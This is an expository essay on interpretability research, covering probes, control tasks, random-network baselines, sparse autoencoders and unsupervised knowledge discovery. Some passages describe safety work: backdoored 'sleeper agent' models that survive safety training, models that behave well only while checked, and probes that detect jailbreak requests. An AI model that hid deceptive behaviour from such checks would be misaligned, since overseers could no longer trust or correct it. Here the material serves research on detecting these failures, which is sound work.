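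Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, extended this approach to large language models. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", they used the subject, verb and object as roles and the words as fillers. The fitted tensor products explained over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models. A probe that reads the subject from an activation does the same job as unbinding the subject role, so the researchers calculated probes from the fitted representation instead of training them. The calculated probes largely matched ordinary ones. The researchers also replaced recorded activations with calculated ones in activation patching, and the correlation between the resulting effects and the standard results was above 0.999.

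This is the strongest sign that the older theory can connect methods that interpretability researchers usually treat separately. But Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used sentences with a fixed structure, so it's less clear how well the account would work on ordinary text.

The theory has also shaped an experiment related to safety. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a small part of a model's activations that researchers can read out as words. They called it a global workspace, a term from cognitive theories of consciousness, but left open whether it represents roles. Roles matter for monitoring a model's thoughts because the same concepts are involved whether the model intends to deceive its user or the user intends to deceive the model.

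*A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) looked for roles in three open models. A linear probe identified who did what with 98% to 99% accuracy from the full activations, but only 57% to 59% from the workspace, where chance was 50%. It did slightly better on a random subspace of the same size. In Smolensky's theory, binding multiplies vectors, and a linear probe can't detect products, so it could have missed the roles. Dawlah and colleagues therefore added a quadratic probe, which can detect products, but it did no better on the workspace than on the random subspace.

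The result is only partly negative. In one of the models, removing the workspace's most active directions at the relevant word cut accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, so the workspace contributed something there. An attempt to steer roles was inconclusive because a check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential account of mechanisms in science, which defines a mechanism as parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. By this definition, a list of a model's important attention heads would give only the parts of a mechanism. In the induction circuit, the parts are two attention heads and the activities are copying and matching. The heads are organised so that the previous-token head acts first, in an earlier layer, and the phenomenon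 is that the model continues a repeated sequence.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) uses this tradition to argue for studying whole systems. It contrasts this approach with explainable AI research that develops a separate tool for each question, such as which features mattered for one decision. Biologists instead coordinate their methods. They break a phenomenon into functions, assign these to parts, and try to build the system up again.

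The two main gains Kästner and Crook expect are better predictions in new situations and more precise control. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label doesn't explain why. Researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

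They admit that this kind of research takes much more time and money, and may be worth it only where the stakes are high. Their main example of good practice is the curve detector study by Olah's team, so in this case the philosophers did more to explain why an existing practice was sound than to change it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and say philosophers should be lasting partners. They take three open problems from the field:

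- **How should researchers divide up a network?** Larger sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers tend to see this as a failure to find the true features. But biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells and molecules without calling one level the true one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by its purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.
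- **What is a feature?** Researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Asking which contents a model represents is different from asking whether its vehicles are neurons or directions.
- **How can researchers detect deception?** On the usual philosophical definitions, deceiving requires an intention and lying requires a belief, and it's controversial whether models have either. Not all concealment is wrong, either. A circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators differs from one that withholds a home address.

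### Can researchers manage without settled definitions?

*Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* uses an example from cancer research to show how philosophy can help scientists. The philosopher Lucie Laplane found that biologists used "stemness", the defining property of stem cells, to mean four different kinds of property. Different cancer therapies implicitly target different kinds, which helped to explain why some therapies work only for certain cancers.

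Interpretability researchers have also argued over the broader question of whether their field has a paradigm. In 1962 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used this word for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific field shares. He argued that when a field accumulates enough results that its paradigm can't explain, it enters a crisis and may replace the paradigm. Many people call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it hasn't yet settled on a paradigm.

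Sharkey disagrees, arguing that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the ideas that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that representations can overlap. He also traces its methods to earlier work, comparing the search for the inputs that most activate a neuron with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 experiments on vision. In his view, polysemantic neurons caused the field's first crisis, and doubts about sparse autoencoders have started a second. He hopes splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations may help, but says the method is still at an early stage.

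*mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an earlier forum post, judges candidate paradigms by how well supported, general and productive they are. It praises the 2021 mathematical account of transformers but finds it too low-level, like using chemistry to answer questions about an organism. It scores the idea that features are directions at 2 out of 5 for generality, partly because "feature" has no clear definition. The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest, since Sharkey argues that a paradigm exists, not that it is good.

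In a sceptical comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai wrote that loose use of words such as "feature" and "circuit" was excusable, and perhaps wise, given how little anyone yet understands. He added that researchers often mean something more precise than they write, and test it by intervening. The earlier post similarly concedes that paradigms may not need full rigour if they lead to measurable improvements in alignment. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that judging work by such measurements favours whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

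Shai also asked what difference the answer would make to an ordinary researcher. Sharkey was unsure it would make much. He said he might once have urged the field to learn more computational neuroscience and connectionism, which could have saved some time, but not a huge amount. This is one person's estimate, but Sharkey knows both fields and had just argued that most of the core ideas were inherited.

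### Where philosophy changed an experiment

The broadest proposals have had the least visible effect. Vilas and colleagues' method remains a proposal, as do Williams and colleagues' suggestions for judging how to divide a network and for distinguishing harmful deception from harmless concealment. Philosophical work on causation has had more practical influence because it helped shape causal abstraction, which researchers use to test their explanations.

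Philosophers also influenced the search for beliefs in language models. In 2023 two teams trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes and found that they generalised poorly. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if it guides behaviour. According to Williams and colleagues, this criticism directly led Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark to build new datasets and to intervene on the representations to check whether they affected the output. Researchers could have learned this without philosophers, because poor generalisation is an ordinary experimental finding and NLP researchers had already distinguished information that is present in a model from information that the model uses.

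The clearest case is research on introspection. Early studies checked only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out in 2023 that a model could give accurate reports without any access to its own internal states, because it learns about similar systems from its training text. He then worked with interpretability researchers on an experiment that controlled for this by comparing how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicted it. If the first model's predictions don't depend on access to its internal states, the second model should do just as well.

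Jack Lindsey at Anthropic drew on this work when he tested whether models notice changes that researchers make to their activations. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald made a further distinction between noticing a change and knowing what it represents. They argued that Lindsey's results show only that models can notice a change.

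## Were known warnings about false findings missed?

The work on introspection showed that a model's accurate reports about itself prove little without a control. Brain-imaging researchers learned a similar lesson in 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to track the emotional situations.

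### Six hundred tests of nothing

The analysis tested many small regions of the brain separately. By convention, a result is significant at the 0.05 level if chance alone would produce one that strong at most 5% of the time. Someone who runs 600 such tests when there is nothing to find will get 600 × 0.05 = 30 false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, the chance of even one false positive among the 600 tests is at most 5%. The salmon's apparent brain activity came from an analysis that did not correct for multiple tests.

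Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake, since a network has thousands of neurons to test. The 2025 paper shows this with a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave the network 300 film reviews and checked, layer by layer, whether the main patterns of activation correlated with a review being positive or negative. Some correlations were significant, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers expected a correction to remove them.

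Other false findings remain after a correction. A probe trained on the random network's activations also beat chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so the probe can learn which words are common in good reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. To catch this mistake, a researcher needs to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which is called a random-network baseline. If the random network scores nearly as well as the trained one, training explains little of the result.

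### Early warnings about saliency maps and probes

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps and found that some still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. A map can outline a dog simply because the photograph does. Such criticism was one reason Chris Olah wanted a new name for his work. The core community therefore knew of this kind of warning from the start, though it concerned a method they had rejected.

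NLP researchers found the same problem with probes that year. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested sentence representations for ten simple linguistic properties. Untrained networks beat many trained ones on several of these tests, including one that involved identifying which words a sentence contained.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, investigated why probes can do well even on an untrained network. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and to do a harder grammatical task with 1,327 possible labels. With all the labelled data, an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on the first task and within 8 on the second. With only 1% of the data, it did worse than every trained model and worse than a baseline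 that gave each word its most common label.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of words and their labels. To check, they trained probes to name neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The random layers preserved the words very well, so a probe with enough examples could itself learn the grammar.

Researchers in reservoir computing had been using this property deliberately. They leave a random network fixed and train only a classifier on its activations. Zhang and Bowman cited this work, including its use in speech recognition. Anyone who knew it would have had reason to expect a probe on an untrained network to perform well.

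### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a second safeguard. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always have label 17 and "run" label 4. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

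On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. This more powerful probe was 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorising, so its high score was weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also show a difference that a comparison with a random-network baseline does not. The table gives results for a linear probe. The untrained network consists of random layers on top of ELMo's own word vectors.

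| Activations from | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it scores much lower on the control task, which suggests that it relies less on recognising individual words.

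Control tasks have a weakness too, because activations that clearly identify each word make random labels easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang's measure assumes that activations cannot help with such labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

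### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The core community used a random-network baseline in one of its first major papers on sparse autoencoders. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer transformer with a random one, and automatic interpretability scores clearly differed between the two. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

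Larger language models gave a different result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- one in which they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread;
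- one in which they did the same but kept the trained word vectors;
- the model as it was before training began.

They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. A language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature activated on those tokens. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for meaningless input were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken's result.

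One explanation is that the autoencoders were right about the random networks. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W outputs

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, only in new directions. An autoencoder that finds them has found real structure, but that structure comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps also preserve the structure and may make the activations sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

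A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned. They tested only one family of models on one dataset.

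In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In their main comparison, the partly randomised autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. For editing facts in the model, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

These figures are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they sound. The most successful restricted version started with random feature directions but could turn each one by up to 37 degrees during training. Two random directions in its 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Turning one 37 degrees towards the other raises that to about 0.6, so this version had plenty of room to learn. When the directions were fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one design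 the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, of widely varying frequency, and could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a judgment on the method itself.

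### Eighty-five circuits for one task

A network that has learned something can still mislead researchers about how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could do this in several ways:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

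They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even a perfect result on this causal test could not show which algorithm the network used.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median circuit readings | Median matches between algorithm and network |
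|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so many interpretations can fit its behavior. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

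Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. If you can learn from the data only that a + b = 5, you can't work out whether a is 2 or 3, however much data you collect. Méloux and colleagues took the term from statistics, citing a 1971 paper. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but claiming to have found the algorithm requires ruling out the others.

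### What a random baseline can catch

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" (revised in 2026), from the same French research unit, sorts such problems into four kinds.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 600 tests without a correction, or a result that changes with the random starting point | Corrections and repeated runs |
| Misspecification | Describing days of the week with one straight direction when the network uses a circle | Report how badly the best available explanation fits |
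| Non-identifiability | Many circuits compute XOR equally well | Ask more of the network, or report all the explanations that fit |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, so the researcher says the network computes it | Comparison with random networks and other baselines |

A random-network baseline mainly addresses the last of these. It would not have helped with XOR, because the network had learned the task and all 85 circuits computed it.

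The paper gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Removing B doesn't change the output, which suggests A produces it, but removing A instead doesn't change the output either. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't settle which component to keep, because A and B are interchangeable.

Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both components. This worked because the researchers knew where the two routes were. In a language model with backup heads, finding the right interventions is the hard part.

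For the failures that random networks can catch, the paper proposes a standard statistical test. The researcher analyses the trained network and many random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

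The authors ran this test with 100 random networks on three probing tasks:

1. **Sentiment.** Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than random versions of BERT. This doesn't prove that training added nothing, since the test used only 1,000 reviews and later layers showed a rising trend.
2. **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random versions.
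3. **Geography.** A probe on Pythia's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. After random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the end clearly beat the random ones.

The geography result shows why the choice of baseline matters. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already probed for geography with a different control, shuffling the right answers among the examples. Shuffling can show whether a probe has found a real link between activations and places, but not whether that link comes from the word vectors or from later layers, because it breaks the link in either case.

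### Does the delay show isolation?

The check reached different methods at very different speeds. The dates below are approximate, because each method developed gradually.

| Method | Early work | Test on random networks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2014 | 2018 | 4 years |
| Probes | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 1 to 3 years |
| Causal abstraction | 2020–2021 | 2025 | 4 to 5 years |
| Circuits | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
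| Sparse autoencoders on transformers | 2023 | 2023 for one layer, 2025 for large models | Under 2 years |

The core community's isolation does not seem to be the main reason methods went without proper baselines. Circuits research lacked them for about five years, but so did causal abstraction for almost as long, and that method came from academic researchers who published at peer-reviewed conferences. Sparse autoencoders, the core community's most popular tool, had a random baseline from the start. Probes lacked proper baselines before the core community used them, and Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that the early studies were soon criticized for this.

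Researchers from the core community also published warnings. In 2023 Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda examined how the results of activation patching depend on experimental choices. A year later Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on causal scrubbing, developed hypothesis tests for circuits with the statistician David Blei and others. The 2025 paper describes their work as the closest existing example of the testing it recommends.

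The core community still shares some of the blame. Olah knew why saliency maps had lost trust, yet random networks did not become a routine check on circuits. Bricken's reassuring result came from a one-layer model, and researchers who had followed the debate over probes would have had good reason to repeat the test on larger models sooner. Heap and colleagues still had to argue for routine baselines in 2025. But this looks more like a habit common to all of interpretability, where researchers adopt a promising method first and look for its false positives later.

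By 2026 the older safeguards appeared in both general teaching material and new experiments. Barez and colleagues give control tasks and selectivity their own heading in their survey. In November, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two adapted versions of Hewitt and Liang's control to check probes on language models' step-by-step reasoning. One tested whether the probes had only learned how far along the reasoning each state was. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

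## Has isolation harmed research that matters for safety?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who had accused the core community of renaming entanglement, argued that isolation was also holding back research on AI safety. Mistakes in this research can be more serious than a false finding about how a model handles grammar, which wastes some researchers' time. A false finding about whether a model is lying could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

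Casper criticized everyone who studied interpretability for the sake of safety, a slightly wider group than the core community. Most of them worked in a few places, knew one another and read the same forum. He had often heard them advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. Neel Nanda still gave similar advice in his 2025 interview with Wiblin, telling newcomers not to read 20 papers first. In a 2022 survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, only one of the 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on the safety community's work.

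### Writing programs to explain networks

Circuit researchers propose an explanation of what a network does and then test it. Casper thought that methods such as causal scrubbing could help test explanations, but that coming up with them was much harder. He compared this step to program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples. Given the pairs 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 5 → 25, it should find "multiply the number by itself". The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. With ten possible instructions, there are 100 programs of two steps and 10 billion of ten steps.

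Computer scientists had written textbooks about this difficulty. Casper thought circuit researchers had avoided it by choosing tasks such as modular addition, where a person can guess the program. He wanted researchers to automate the search because nobody could count on guessing the mechanism behind an unexpected and dangerous behaviour. He pointed to existing work that turned networks into decision trees or short programs, and he thought some of it was ahead of the safety community's work on that community's own goals.

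One commenter found the comparison interesting but doubted that mechanistic interpretability had to involve program synthesis, and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word. The commenter added that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper replied that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend towards competitive tools.

The commenter was right about the word, since Casper named no synthesis algorithm that circuit researchers had reinvented. At most, he could accuse them of neglecting synthesis research. He also conceded that the research he recommended had not scaled to large problems either, so it is hard to say what anyone lost by ignoring it. His call for automation has held up better. By 2026, Barez and colleagues counted automated interpretability among the field's six main research orientations. Much of that work uses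 language models to propose and test explanations, a method researchers could not have found in the synthesis textbooks of 2023.

### Backdoors as a model of deception

A model with a backdoor, also called a trojan, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. Safety researchers worry about a model that learns by itself to behave well only while people are checking. Casper argued that finding and removing this behavior was almost the same technical task as finding and removing a backdoor, although the causes differ. He added that many safety researchers already knew this and were doing excellent work on backdoors, so he was hardly accusing them of neglect.

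A commenter objected that deception is a much vaguer category than backdoors. A backdoored model produces very different outputs when its input contains the trigger, but a deceptive model may show no such change. For example, a model that slightly exaggerates its success in every report has no trigger to find. Whether that counts as deception depends partly on the reasoning behind it.

The comparison has been useful for experiments. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such training may not stop deception. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists catching these "synthetic sleeper agents" among the practical uses of probes. The commenter's objection still limits what such results prove, because a detector that works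 on planted triggers might miss deception that has no trigger.

### Models built to be understood

Most safety researchers tried to explain models after training. Casper wanted them to also train models that would be easier to explain, for example by removing unneeded weights or dividing the network into modules. Researchers could then apply their usual methods to these models.

Casper acknowledged one exception. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic designed an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that fewer are active together. Earlier networks, including AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, had used such competition for years. Casper complained that the Anthropic paper barely discussed this history and so made the technique look newer than it was.

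Researchers now think the recommended approach is worth pursuing. The 2026 survey has a section on interpretability by design, which covers models trained with sparse weights, sparse attention or sparse features. This doesn't show that an earlier start would have made models safer. Neglect also wasn't the only reason for the delay, since Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models without superposition and given up.

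Some critics rejected Casper's premise. One argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Another said that groups within a field often study the same topic in different terms, and that two papers on one topic rarely do the same technical thing. This critic said that to show harm, Casper would need to point to a specific result that somebody had presented as new, and to the confusion or waste that followed. Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. His best candidate for a specific case was a method for finding out what a model knows.

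### Searching for a model's knowledge

A probe normally learns from labelled examples. That becomes a problem if a model knows things that people cannot check, because nobody can supply the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them, called contrast-consistent search:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
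2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from the first and the average of all the "No" texts from the second, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

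The first term rewards consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, although the two probes give opposite answers on whether cats are mammals. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy, and described how statements joined by "and" could in principle show which assignment is correct without labels.

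The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test material. The method got 71.2% right, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with absurd answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the new method's accuracy stayed above 80%. They noted that starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused by the unusual prompt rather than misled by falsehoods.

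Casper complained that the paper called its classifier a probe without discussing research on probes, and that others had already trained probes without ordinary labels. The paper supports the first complaint. Its related-work section covers prompting and truthfulness, and its references include none of the main papers on probing, such as Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks.

Isolation is a poor explanation for the omission, however. Co-author Dan Klein is a long-established NLP researcher at Berkeley, and the paper went through peer review at a major machine learning conference, so the gap should have been easier to notice.

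### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is

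[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The property could be, for example, whether a question contains an even number of letters. The proof shows only that such a probe exists, so Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also tested what the method learns in practice.

Researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. The probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

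In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the text to be classified, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the test with her stated opinion, for instance, a probe could succeed by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

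*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the answer word, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues had data that suggested this. Taking the main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations got 70.1% right, nearly as much as the full method, even though it ignores consistency. They took this as a sign that truth is prominent inside models, but Farquhar's experiments suggest that the method finds whatever is prominent.

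Part of this was predictable from earlier research on probes. Anyone who knew about control tasks, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels, might have thought of testing an arbitrary property such as banana or shed. But control tasks address probes that are powerful enough to memorise their labels. Here there were no labels, and the problem was that the loss was too weak to identify knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues point to a closer precedent from disentanglement research, Locatello's 2019 proof about unlabelled data. Since that proof was outside the probing literature, better references on probes might not have been enough.

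The safety community also corrected the mistake quickly. Robert Huben suggested on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, the month the paper appeared, that a model might contain many truth-like features. Fabien Roger reported there in March 2023 that he had built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, and Scott Emmons argued in May that most of the performance came from the paired texts. Farquhar's proof followed in December 2023. Even if wider reading had prevented the error, it would have saved at most a year on this method, and probably less.

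### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders were a larger investment. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

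The team expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to rely on the right concepts, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested generalisation on 3,850 from other sources, which included new jailbreaks.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features fit them well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

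Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks that included identifying basketball players and front-page headlines. For each task, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on a validation set, then tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the choices helped. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing sparse autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs either.

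One feature that responded to the phrase "living room" ranked English examples correctly 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its score dropped to 64% on a French translation of the same text, because it responded to the English words and not to the concept.

The researchers also found that a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Probes on sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes only 2.2% of the time when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse autoencoder probes could use every token in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could too. In the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that they saw this pattern repeatedly, and that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

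Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length, and differences between models. They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Nanda said in the interview with Wiblin that his team's autoencoders for one family of models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as GPT-3.

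Nanda was a senior author of both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Nanda replied that the gap was still large enough to suggest that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He added that the experiment was only one reason for the change, because other practical tests had also failed, known flaws were accumulating, and the few successes seemed niche.

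### What sparse autoencoders may be good for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the mixed results by distinguishing known concepts from unknown ones. To detect a known concept, such as harmful requests, you can label some examples and train a probe. But if you want to find out what makes people click on a headline, you don't yet know what to label. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts, and you can check which of them predict clicks. Peng and colleagues cite successful studies of headlines and of partisanship in speeches to Congress, as well as Anthropic's work on what a model represents while it writes a poem or adds numbers.

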